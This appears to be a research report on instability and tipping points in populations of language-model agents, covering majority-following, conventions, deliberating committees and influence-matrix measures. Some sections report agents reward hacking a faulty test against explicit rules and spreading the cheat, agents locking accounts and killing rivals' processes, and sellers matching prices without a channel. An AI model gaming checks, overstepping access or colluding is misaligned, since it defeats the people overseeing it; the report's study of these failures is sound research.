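Averaging over many agents can leave a cycle in place and make it easier to see. In the routing game with two equal roads, an extremely large crowd switches roads every round, so its behaviour is perfectly predictable even though its equilibrium is unstable.

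### Why some large groups stop agreeing

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found what looks like the opposite effect, in which small groups reach agreement but large ones do not. Each agent held one of two meaningless opinions, and the group started evenly split. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of everyone else's opinions and then picked its own.

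Let m be the lead of the first opinion, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody does). For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent flips a coin, and at high β it almost always joins the majority. According to the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, all ten models followed this law, but the 2024 paper names GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception. It sometimes leaned against a small majority.

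For a very large group, the rule becomes

m' = −m + tanh(βm)

At an even split, m = 0, the Jacobian is the single number β − 1. If β is below 1, the split is stable and the group never takes sides. The group reaches agreement only if β is above 1, which makes the split unstable and moves the group towards one opinion or the other.

Unanimity is harder to reach than a majority. Once nearly everyone agrees, each agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below one only if

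β > ½ ln N

The required β rises from about 2.0 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, while most models' β fell as the list of opinions got longer. It dropped below the requirement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Above these sizes, the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents. The published version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026), put the limit for advanced models above 1,000 agents.

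De Marzo and colleagues describe large groups as losing stability, but they use the word in a different sense from this report. At β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent whatever the group's size, which is one agent in 50 or 21 in 1,000. The group of 50 is unanimous about a third of the time and the group of 1,000 almost never, yet the 98–2 split varies less in the larger group. If β falls below 1, the group fluctuates around an even split, which is a stable fixed point.

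The experiment also measures how interaction strength changes with group size. Near an even split, one agent's opinion shifts another's by an amount proportional to β/N. The combined influence of all the others is then β, which stays the same or falls as the group grows. May's limit on size applies only if the influence of one agent on another does not weaken in this way.

Itkin argues that β falls because models have trouble reading long lists. The models followed a three-to-one majority at every group size, and only their response to narrow majorities weakened as groups grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, β stopped falling. Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, identified the majority perfectly without the totals.

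Some evidence suggests that the models are not simply failing to count. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as lists got longer. GPT-4o's answers also stayed accurate with longer lists when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. Perhaps the model can count but does not do so when asked only which opinion to support.

The two papers also define the limit differently. Itkin counts a group as able to reach consensus whenever β stays above 1, and so finds no limit for DeepSeek, whose β stayed near 1.9. If consensus required unanimity, the limit would be about 45 agents, although about 97% of a larger group would still be on one side.

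### Tipping points

A population with several stable outcomes is hardest to predict near the boundary between them. Baumann and Starnini located that boundary for political posts in their networks of 1,000 agents. A randomly chosen fraction of agents shared a post at the start. The others reconsidered whether to share it each time more of their contacts had done so, and they could not undo a share.

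To predict the outcome, Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharing contacts, about two million queries per post. If fⱼ is the probability of sharing when j contacts have done so, an agent with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share. The probability that it has done so by then is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

They fed this into a mean-field theory for networks, which predicted the spread of all four posts well. On random networks with an average of five contacts, 6% to 21% of agents, depending on the post, had to share it at the start for it to reach half the population. Raising the initial fraction of sharers from just below this tipping point to just above it increased the post's final reach from a small minority of agents to most of them.

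Prediction errors are largest near the tipping point. If one extra sharer leads directly to G more, the feedback multiplier is 1/(1 − G), as in the model of financial agents. Near the tipping point G approaches 1, so a tiny error in the measured response can change the forecast from a failed post to a successful one.

The response also depends on the number of contacts, so predictions that ignored this number were wrong. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. Each contact's influence therefore weakened much more slowly than the number of contacts grew, so in this setting, unlike in the majority-following groups, having more contacts increases their combined influence.

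These results come from one small model, Mistral 7B, and one prompt. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so a complete table of their responses was almost certain to predict what they did. Predicting agents with long histories would require a much larger table.

Agents that never change their minds can also push a population over a tipping point. For example, in the majority-following equation at β = 2, suppose nearly everyone holds one opinion and a committed minority always supports the other. If the minority is 15% of the population, about 88% of the remaining agents keep their original opinion. At 17%, about 98% of them switch.

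Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured such thresholds in the naming game. The required minority varied from run to run in small populations but settled at a fixed fraction of the population in large ones. A threshold of 3% would mean 30 agents in a population of 1,000 and 30,000 in a population of a million, so growth protects a convention against a fixed number of dissenters but not a fixed share.

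The fraction depended heavily on the two words. In one DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents. For some pairs of words in Llama populations, both consensus states were unstable, and no committed group of any size could establish a lasting consensus on its word. A different Llama model showed the same kind of persistent instability with "less" and "more".

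Adding a third word could raise or lower the threshold even if no agent was committed to that word. Giving agents more actions to choose from can thus affect how stable a convention is without changing the number of agents.

### Cheating that spreads through a network

Agents in the naming game earn points by matching, so they have a reason to copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking can spread among agents even when their instructions forbid it. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

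Vaid ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. On one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated this way when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was designed to always cheat, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

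The honest state looks unstable, with cheating growing by about 40% per round. The planted cheat cannot have been the only source, because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose. Most of the first 11% to cheat must have started some other way. Repeated failures on the faulty test may have contributed. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The networks ran for only five rounds, too few to tell where the growth would stop.

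Vaid kept the networks the same size but compared teams of different sizes that had no earlier work to look at. None of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. Team size alone therefore seems to matter little. The number of visible colleagues could matter more, because one cheater was often enough to prompt copying. If 2% of agents cheat at random, the chance of seeing at least one cheater is 11% for an agent with six neighbours and 64% for an agent with 50.

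How far cheating spreads also depends on the model and on what the other agents write. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%.

The spread in the networks ended with the problem that had caused it. All 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. In another of Vaid's experiments, cheating did continue on a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

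Contagion is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which undesired behaviour seemed to spread among agents through a message board. But the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents already inclined to cheat more than it led others to start.

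### Why agreement settles and competition may not

The rewards in the naming game help the population settle on one word. Once a word is ahead, agents have more reason to use it, which increases its lead. The noise also nearly disappears near consensus, because agents that remember only one word almost always repeat it. Only two agents act at a time, so the population cannot overshoot as drivers do when they all change roads at once.

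The other experiments settle for different reasons. In a very large majority-following group, the lead m is a single quantity that changes gradually. It cannot cycle, because the same rule would have to make it both rise and fall from the same value. In the experiment on sharing posts, the number of sharers can only increase, so it must eventually stop changing.

These results are consistent with the theory of learning in games. Both players in the naming game always receive the same payoff, and Sanders and colleagues rarely saw chaos when payoffs were positively correlated. Their claim that chaos becomes the norm with many players applies to games where players' payoffs are unrelated or opposed.

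Agents in the naming game also remember only their last five interactions, and in the theory, forgetting quickly is a form of damping. All agents within a population share one table of responses, so they lack the lasting differences that May's spread-driven instability needs.

The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of learning. The table in the naming game never changes, and Vaid's agents had fixed weights. A trading firm that retrains its agents on last month's results changes their table during the game, and its competitors may retrain in response. The mean-field model would then also need equations for how the tables change, and a consensus that is stable with fixed tables could become unstable. Testing this would require populations of several sizes whose agents have opposed interests and keep learning. Johnson's scarce-resource game comes closer because its agents compete and some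 learn, but it had at most 15 agents.

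## Small differences that grow in groups of language-model agents

In most of the populations that became more predictable as they grew, the agents chose between two words or two opinions. Groups that argue in free text could behave differently, because one changed sentence can change everything the agents write afterwards. Researchers have seen small differences grow in committees of five agents, but the evidence that this growth is chaotic is weak, and nobody seems to have measured whether differences grow faster in larger groups.

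### Committees that reached different decisions

The main evidence comes from two versions of the committee study by Shimao and colleagues. In the first version, *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (2026), committees of five agents discussed 12 policy questions, such as which health-care system a country should adopt. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a short argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option. Each agent could see the last 15 arguments and everyone's latest preferences.

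The models ran on their developers' servers, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. The same prompt still gave varying answers in about 40–50% of trials, though people often expect a temperature of zero to make a model repeatable.

Shimao and colleagues ran each committee about 20 times and averaged the five agents' preferences in every round. They then measured the typical distance between runs. Their estimate of the Lyapunov exponent (the average rate at which nearby paths separate) was the slope of the logarithm of this distance from round 3 to round 20. For the health-care question, the estimates were:

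| Committee | Rate per round | Growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Differences could also change the decision. On an immigration question, 9 of 20 identical committees with roles reached a different decision from the most common one. Without roles, all 20 reached the same decision.

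### Growth or accumulated noise

These rates are low compared with the chaotic logistic map, where differences double at every step. In the fastest of these committees, differences took about seven rounds to double.

A bigger problem is that the servers added new noise in every round. If each round shifted a committee's average preference by a small random amount and nothing amplified the shifts, the distance between two runs would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting the same line to rounds 3 to 20 of this process gives a rate of about 0.051, almost exactly the rate for two of the four committees in the table. Across all 12 questions, 21 of the 24 rates for single-model committees were below 0.051.

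Shimao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rounds to test whether their rates could have arisen by chance. The result for the immigration question was clearly significant. However, accumulated noise would also give a significant result, because it too makes runs drift apart over time.

They also found that committees with roles diverged at about the same rate at a temperature of 0.7 as at zero, and took this as a sign that the instability comes from the committee's structure. But larger random shifts would raise the whole curve without changing its slope on a logarithmic scale, so accumulated noise would also produce about the same rate at both temperatures.

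The later version, *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, avoids this problem by using deterministic committees, which ran on the open model Qwen2.5-7B and gave identical results when rerun with nothing changed. Their preferences still diverged across 20 rewordings of each question, so noise between runs can't explain the divergence.

The first version included only six rewordings, all of the immigration question and all run on the developers' servers. Four led to one decision and two to another. Identical reruns had disagreed at least as much, so this split provides little evidence about the effect of wording.

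Rewording the question still isn't quite the same as changing the starting conditions. In the original protocol, each agent rereads the question on every turn, so the new wording keeps influencing the discussion. This alone could make two stable committees separate, if the two wordings led them to settle in slightly different states, but the separation would eventually level off. A cleaner test would change one early message and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

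### Roles, mixed models and memory

Shimao and colleagues find that giving agents different roles and mixing models each increase divergence. The roles were a Chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. In the health-care committees, either change alone raised the rate of divergence, but the two together gave a lower rate than mixing models alone.

The effect of roles is less general than this example suggests. In single-model committees, roles raised the rate on six of the 12 questions and lowered it on the other six. The average rose from 0.025 to 0.037, mostly because of a large increase on the immigration question. Without roles, a majority of the agents always agreed on that question in the first round, so runs had little room to drift apart.

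Mixing models may have increased divergence partly because of which models were in the mix. The single-model committees ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which had a divergence rate of only 0.005 on the immigration question without roles. Committees made up entirely of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were all in the mixed committees, had rates of 0.031 to 0.069. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with any of these models would probably have increased divergence even without mixing.

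On the immigration question, much of the effect of roles seems to come from the Chair, whose job was to bring the different views together. The Chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while each of the others changed less than once. When the experimenters deleted the Chair's instructions but kept the agent, the rate fell from 0.084 to 0.030 and all 20 runs reached the same decision. Deleting the instructions lowered the rate on all five questions they tried, although the effect was statistically clear on only two.

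Shortening the agents' memory from 15 arguments to three lowered the rate on all four questions tested. This is consistent with an early difference continuing to influence the discussion for as long as agents can read it. But a short memory would also stop noise from accumulating, so the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Where the first difference comes from

Rounding is one source of differences between runs of the same prompt on a server. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Processors that split a calculation into parallel parts may add the parts in a different order each time.

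Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens to such errors inside Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt and compared the model's final internal state before and after. They found three regimes:

- The smallest changes vanish in rounding, and the result is identical to the last digit.
- Somewhat larger changes survive the first layers. Rounding errors then dominate the result, which can jump.
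- Still larger changes affect the result more than rounding does.

More precise arithmetic moves the boundaries between these regimes but does not remove them.

Rounding matters most when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tried a grid of changes no larger than a hundred-millionth. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points.

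They call this behaviour chaotic, but chaos usually refers to long-run motion, and a single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers. They also suggest that rounding causes a significant share of failures in multi-agent systems, but they tested only single models, so this remains a hypothesis.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* traces how differences inside a model carry over into a committee's discussion. The experimenters disturbed a model's internal state at one token and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The tokens changed in 11.8% of trials where the top two tokens were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the leading token was far ahead. The disturbances ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the size of the internal state, all far larger than a rounding error, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary reruns.

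They then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. In all 15 cases the later text kept differing from the original, but only four led to a change in preferences or the decision, and three of those changed the final decision.

The experiment did not compare the committee with a single agent, so it doesn't show that interaction made the differences larger. Interaction may even make them smaller. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a social-media echo chamber with four families of models. Interaction amplified the effect of small changes in some cases and weakened it in others, depending on the model and the change.

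### Why early separation does not prove chaos

A Lyapunov exponent describes how infinitesimally small differences grow on average over an infinite time. Differences between texts can't be infinitesimal, because any two different texts differ by at least one token. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found that in single models, differences grow in jumps. They consider this, together with the fact that the motion stays bounded, a sign of chaos. But a single average rate describes this growth poorly, because the difference stays the same for many tokens and then increases suddenly.

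The committees also stop after 20 rounds. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a positive exponent does not guarantee that finite differences grow at that rate over a finite time. A system can also be very sensitive in the short run without a positive exponent. Short-run sensitivity is probably what matters to someone who relies on a committee's decision.

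*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives a common working definition, under which a bounded system is chaotic if its estimated exponent is positive. Preferences are bounded, so any committee with a positive estimated exponent would qualify, even one that started near the boundary between settling on one verdict and settling on another. To rule out that possibility, experimenters would have to run committees for much longer and see whether the preferences ever stop moving.

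The answer also depends on what we measure. For the 15 changed texts, we would find lasting separation every time if we measured wording, but only four times if we measured preferences or decisions. Measuring text can also miss instability. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), a small model received its own output back in continuous form instead of as single tokens. Its most probable tokens repeated the same cycle of seven, but tiny differences in the underlying numbers nearly doubled with each repetition.

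The later version of the committee study still reports a rate calculated like a Lyapunov exponent, but only as an index of instability.

### Consistent answers are not the same as stability

All these committees had five agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number from one to eight, but measured accuracy and consistency rather than the growth of differences. Its agents all ran on the same model and spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the group's answer.

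They report that accuracy rises as the first agents join and then falls. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. In this test they added filler text so that every group read the same amount, which suggests that long prompts were not the main cause of the decline.

The evidence for the rising part is weak. Each group answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the increase from 61% to 73% is a difference of six answers out of 51. Llama-3.1-70B often did best as a single agent. In formal logic, its accuracy fell from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

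Li and colleagues measured consistency by comparing accuracy across the three repetitions. In formal logic, one Llama agent scored the same every time, while the standard deviation for five agents was 12.7 percentage points. According to the paper, consistency generally falls as agents are added but can recover in larger groups because those groups fail in the same way each time. The researchers call this "pseudo-stability".

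That explanation doesn't cover every recovery. In philosophy, Llama's results varied most with four agents. Larger groups were more consistent and more accurate, with accuracy rising from 61% with four agents to 75% with eight. According to the paper's appendix, on one question so many agents repeated the correct answer, which the model already favoured, that they outweighed earlier confusion. Not every subject showed a recovery. In computer science, results varied most with seven agents.

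Neither kind of recovery shows whether the groups were dynamically stable, because consistency compares the final results of repeated runs, while stability concerns what happens to a small disturbance during a run. A group can have either property without the other. The deterministic committees were perfectly consistent but sensitive to rewording, and random word choice can make a stable group inconsistent.

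A group that always fails in the same way could be stable at a bad answer, or it could be unstable but start from the same point each time. Li and colleagues did not disturb their groups' discussions, so their results fit either explanation. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal answers, because two runs can get different questions wrong.

### Qian's preregistered test

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published predictions and pass marks before running experiments on small groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Publishing these first makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards.

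In the first set of experiments, agents received different clues about a hidden state and bet on what it was. Those that bet correctly shared the pool. In the second set, agents repeatedly chose positions that earned different rewards.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The difference between two agents' growth in wealth equals the difference in the information they claim to have | Held |
| When clues are independent given the hidden state, an extra agent adds less to a larger coalition | Held |
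| This reverses for two clues that are useless separately but informative together | Held |
| No coalition's wealth grows faster than the uncertainty about the hidden state allows | Held |
| In a 40-round market, better-informed agents end up richer | Held in 4 of 5 runs, the pass mark |
| Agents with identical information end up equally rich | Failed; 2 of 4 usable runs passed |
| Misalignment in a population rises smoothly with rewards and falls with control | Could not be tested |
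| Lowering the reward works better than increasing control | Inconclusive |

The first prediction is a mathematical identity for agents that calculate probabilities correctly, so it mainly tests whether the model calculates them correctly. The failed prediction is more relevant to instability. Agents tended to bet everything they had, so a small random difference between two identical agents' bets in one round could create a permanent wealth gap without any exponential growth. In one run, the pair ended with 75% and 25% of the wealth.

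The test of the misalignment prediction used 20 agents, each choosing a position from 0 to 15. The ordinary reward was highest at position 12, where it was 12g, and position 0 carried a control bonus of γ. Agents also gained by choosing the same position as their neighbours. According to the formula being tested, the average distance from position 0 is proportional to Vg/γ, where V measures how spread out the agents are.

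The formula requires the agents to stay spread out, but in all 72 runs they gathered at or near one position. None of the nine combinations of g and γ met the preset conditions for a test. This result is evidence against one smooth formula, not against mean-field theory in general, which predicted the naming game well.

The population instead had two main outcomes. Whenever the control bonus was larger than 12g, all eight runs ended with every agent at position 0. When it was much smaller than 12g, they ended near position 12. In between, runs with the same settings could end differently. At γ = 6 and g = 0.7, for instance, seven runs ended with average positions between 10 and 15, and one ended almost exactly at 0.

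Qian suggests that chance early in a run can decide between the two outcomes. Judging by the individual results, the starting set-up seems to be at least part of the cause. In three of the nine combinations, one run ended near 0 while most others ended near 12, and that run had the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's random settings) in all three. But the seed did not fully determine the outcome. When Qian raised the control bonus from 6 to 6.5, which should have made position 0 more attractive, the run with that seed ended at position 12.

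## Measuring and lowering the risk of instability in AI agent populations

To apply these theories to deployed agents, we need to know what changes in the agents, how fast, what pulls it back, and which agents affect which others. With language-model agents, at least four things can change:

| What adapts | Rough pace | What damps it |
|---|---|---|
| Context (the text an agent reads before it acts) | Seconds to minutes | The original instructions, which the agent rereads, and the loss of old messages |
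| Stored memory (notes kept between sessions) | Hours to weeks | Deletion of old notes |
| Weights | Weeks to months | Small training steps |
| The mix of models in use | Months | The cost of switching |

Each row can form its own feedback loop. A population could be stable over an afternoon of messages but unstable over a year in which owners keep retraining their agents.

May's argument applies to agents with frozen weights as well as to agents that learn. It assumes a steady state and agents that react to one another, and a model with frozen weights still reacts to what it reads. Agents can also overshoot on a shared resource without learning. The results of Galla and Farmer and of Sanders and colleagues do require learning, because their players shift towards actions that have worked well.

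An agent with frozen weights can still learn in this sense if it keeps a record of past results. If it adds up its last 20 payoffs, for example, its forgetting rate α is roughly 1/20. We could estimate its intensity of choice, β, by editing the recorded payoffs and measuring how much the odds of each action change.

Selection can also change how a population of agents behaves without retraining. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which later generations of agents could inherit strategies that had worked well. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined. Selection would similarly change the mix of models if owners kept switching to whichever model earned the most.

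Agents affect one another directly through messages and indirectly through prices, queues and shared files. If a developer updates a model, all the agents that use it may change together. This is a common shock, and it belongs outside the matrix of influences because the agents have not influenced one another.

### Building an influence matrix

The definition of the Jacobian suggests a way to measure stability. For agents that bid in rounds, it would work like this:

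1. Choose one number per agent, such as its bid, and let the population run until the numbers stop drifting.
2. Raise agent 1's bid by 10 and run one more round. Then go back to the same starting point and run the round without the change.
3. For every agent, take the difference between the two runs and divide it by 10. If agent 2 bids 4 more, agent 1's influence on it is 0.4. If the agents act partly by chance, average over many pairs of runs.
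4. Do the same for each of the other agents. The results form a matrix with one column for each agent we disturbed. The diagonal shows how much of its own deviation each agent carries over.
5. Calculate the eigenvalues. Small disturbances die out if the largest absolute value is below one.

Suppose that no agent carries over its own deviation and that every influence is 0.4. The leading eigenvalue is then 0.4 times the number of other agents. If everyone starts 10 above their usual bid:

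- With three agents, the eigenvalue is 0.8, and the deviation shrinks to 8, 6.4 and 5.1.
- With four agents, it is 1.2, and the deviation grows to 12, 14.4 and 17.3.
- If each agent's total incoming influence stays at 0.8, four agents influence one another by about 0.27 each and a hundred by about 0.008. The eigenvalue is 0.8 in both cases, so adding agents changes nothing.

We cannot tell from a test with three agents which of these patterns a larger group will follow. We would need to measure the influences in groups of at least two sizes.

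The matrix also describes only small changes around one state. A simple way to check whether a disturbance is small enough is to halve it and see whether the responses halve too. They may not with free text, since changing a single word can have no effect or a large one.

Noise is a more serious problem in large populations. Suppose each bid varies by about 10 from run to run. The difference between two runs is then off by about 14, which causes an error of 1.4 in each entry of the matrix. Averaging 200 pairs of runs for each agent reduces the error to 0.1. But by the circular law, independent errors of 0.1 in a 100 × 100 matrix produce eigenvalues of up to 0.1 × √100 = 1. So even after 20,000 pairs of runs, a hundred agents that ignored one another would seem on the edge of instability.

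Other methods need fewer experiments. Raising every bid by the same amount gives each agent's total incoming influence in one experiment, which is enough to detect mean-driven instability. For spread-driven instability, we could measure a random sample of pairs in both directions, estimate the connectance, spread and correlation, remove the variance due to noise from the spread, and then use May's formula, which assumes that the influences have no further structure.

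For agents that retrain, one "round" lasts as long as the retraining. We would have to change one firm's agent, wait for its competitors to retrain, and compare the result with what would have happened without the change. That is probably feasible only in a simulation.

*ValueFlow* (2026) comes close to this procedure with real language models. It measured how easily single agents changed their expressed values, then disturbed all five agents in the first layer of a network and tracked the effect through later layers. The disturbance faded quickly for values on which single agents were hard to sway, and more slowly for the others. This is evidence that a group's response can be predicted from its members' responses. But the experiment kept the number of agents per layer fixed, so it does not show how influence changes with group size.

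### Proposed warning signs

Several proposals from 2026 use eigenvalues or related quantities to judge groups of agents, but most assume the influences between agents instead of measuring them.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) treats made-up claims as a disturbance that spreads. The share of made-up claims in each round is the previous round's share multiplied by an influence matrix, plus any new made-up claims. The old claims die out if the matrix's spectral radius is below one. However, the matrix's entries come from an assumed formula that combines a claim's confidence, the disagreement between two agents and their positions in the network.

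Jamshidi ran six real agents on three models and had them answer 1,317 questions over five rounds. Without an attack, the share of made-up claims in the last round was 0.94 times the share in the first. Under three kinds of attack, this ratio was 1.12 to 1.45. Jamshidi interprets values above 1 as amplification.

That growth can happen without instability. Suppose the agents add the same number of new false claims every round and pass on 31% of the old ones. The total then levels off at about 1.45 times its starting level by the fifth round. So even the largest increase is compatible with a spectral radius of 0.31, far below the threshold. Under two of the three attacks, agents without a defence also adopted false claims less often in the second round than in the first.

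Jamshidi's simpler indicator, the "reproduction number", is the average of the agents' total incoming influences. It can miss instability in uneven networks. In a star of 100 agents with influences of 0.2, the average is about 0.4, but the spectral radius is about 2. In the experiment, the reproduction number was 0.86 on a ring under attack, which should mean that false claims die out, but their share grew by 18%.

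*Contagion Networks* (2026) sets its threshold for instability too low. It uses an influence matrix for three agents that evaluate one another, and treats the network as amplifying disturbances if the matrix's leading eigenvalue is above 0. But in its linear equation, the next disturbance is the matrix times the current one, so disturbances grow only if the eigenvalue is above 1. By the paper's criterion, the three agents with influences of 0.4 would amplify disturbances, although every disturbance eventually dies out. A threshold of 0 would be right only if each agent also kept all of its own deviation from one step to the next.

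*CASPIAN* (2026) uses singular values to detect attacks that spread between agents. Singular values measure how much a matrix can amplify a disturbance in one step, so they suit one-off cascades. If one agent responds to another with strength 10 and the other responds with strength 0.05, the largest singular value is 10, but the largest eigenvalue is about 0.7.

*CASPIAN* also treats a shrinking gap between the two largest singular values as a sign that influence is starting to persist. But in the example with influences of 0.4, the gap widens from 0.4 to 0.8 when the fourth agent makes the group unstable. The gap is therefore not a test of stability, though it may still help to detect attacks.

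In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) try to predict failures from the communication layout alone, before any agent runs. They compared a chain of 12 agents, a star in which a judge combines four proposals, and a mesh of four agents that criticise one another and vote. They ran 100 trials per layout, with agents running on Qwen2.5-7B and updating a small record over 12 steps.

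| Layout | Spectral radius | Total error | Condition number | Effect of a disturbance on the final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 10.0 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 13.0 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 28.6 | 444 |

The spectral radius predicted that the chain would be the most stable layout, but the chain made the largest errors. Parks and Alharthi attribute this to noise, because a chain passes on every agent's small errors while the other layouts average four agents at each step. They expected averaging to halve the total error, and it fell by a little over 40%. The condition number, which measures how sensitive the result is to changes in the input, correctly ranked the layouts by how much the disturbance affected them. With three layouts, a useless measure would get the order right one time in six, and Parks and Alharthi say the ranking carries very little statistical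 weight.

Their method cannot show how the number of agents affects stability, because it builds in the dilution assumption by scaling each agent's incoming influence to add up to one. With their settings, the spectral radius is 10 for every layout in which all agents can reach one another, whether it has four agents or four thousand.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate a new way of assessing AI risk. The derivation does not show that AI agents meet those models' assumptions. The review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives different stability criteria for different types of interaction, so we would have to measure how AI agents interact before choosing which criteria to apply.

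### What a developer has observed

The best evidence on how groups of current agents fail comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It does not measure eigenvalues or Lyapunov exponents, but several of its experiments resemble situations the theory describes.

Interacting agents can overload a shared resource. Agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent probably had more reason to send frequent requests when the others did. But Anthropic reports only totals, so we can't tell whether the request rate kept growing, oscillated or settled at a very high level.

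Similarity between agents also matters. When 30 agents running on the same model started a software project at the same time, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Agents this similar would all respond to an overloaded server by making the same correction at once.

Anthropic also varied the number of agents, having groups of 10 to 80 spend 12 hours building a game. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fraction of proposed code changes that made it into the shared project fell steeply as groups grew. Many of the changes conflicted, as might be expected when the number of pairs of agents rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80. Newer models had most of their changes accepted even in groups of 80. The acceptance rate measures coordination rather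 than stability, but these results suggest that the effect of agent count depends on the model.

Conflict can escalate among as few as three agents. In one experiment, Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock accounts and kill each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the two older models ended by force or never settled. Group size was the same in every run, so the difference in outcomes came from how the models responded to provocation.

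### Fewer or weaker links

Operators can lower the number of partners per agent, which sets the stability limit in May's model and in network games. Two of the newer models in Anthropic's game project, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did this on their own, avoiding conflicts by keeping almost entirely to their own files. As a result, they hardly worked together, whereas Sonnet 5 shared code and still had most of its changes accepted.

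A search for software vulnerabilities suggests how much links between agents can help. Forty-five agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. Only 12 were found by both groups. The connected agents used about four times as much text and could search more of the code, but in the areas both groups searched, the two groups found vulnerabilities at about the same rate per unit of text. Communication seems to have helped mainly by letting agents build tools, specialise and choose where to look.

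Agents can still influence each other through a shared environment after their message links are cut. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight competing sellers agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading public listings. For the overloaded job queue, Anthropic suggests more communication, through a forum where agents agree on rules.

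Operators can also weaken the links instead of removing them. Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to agents that have made false claims, checks claims externally and switches off the worst agents. On a fully connected network under attack, it reduced the growth in false claims from 37% to 1%. Because it combines several measures, we don't know how much weakening the links contributed.

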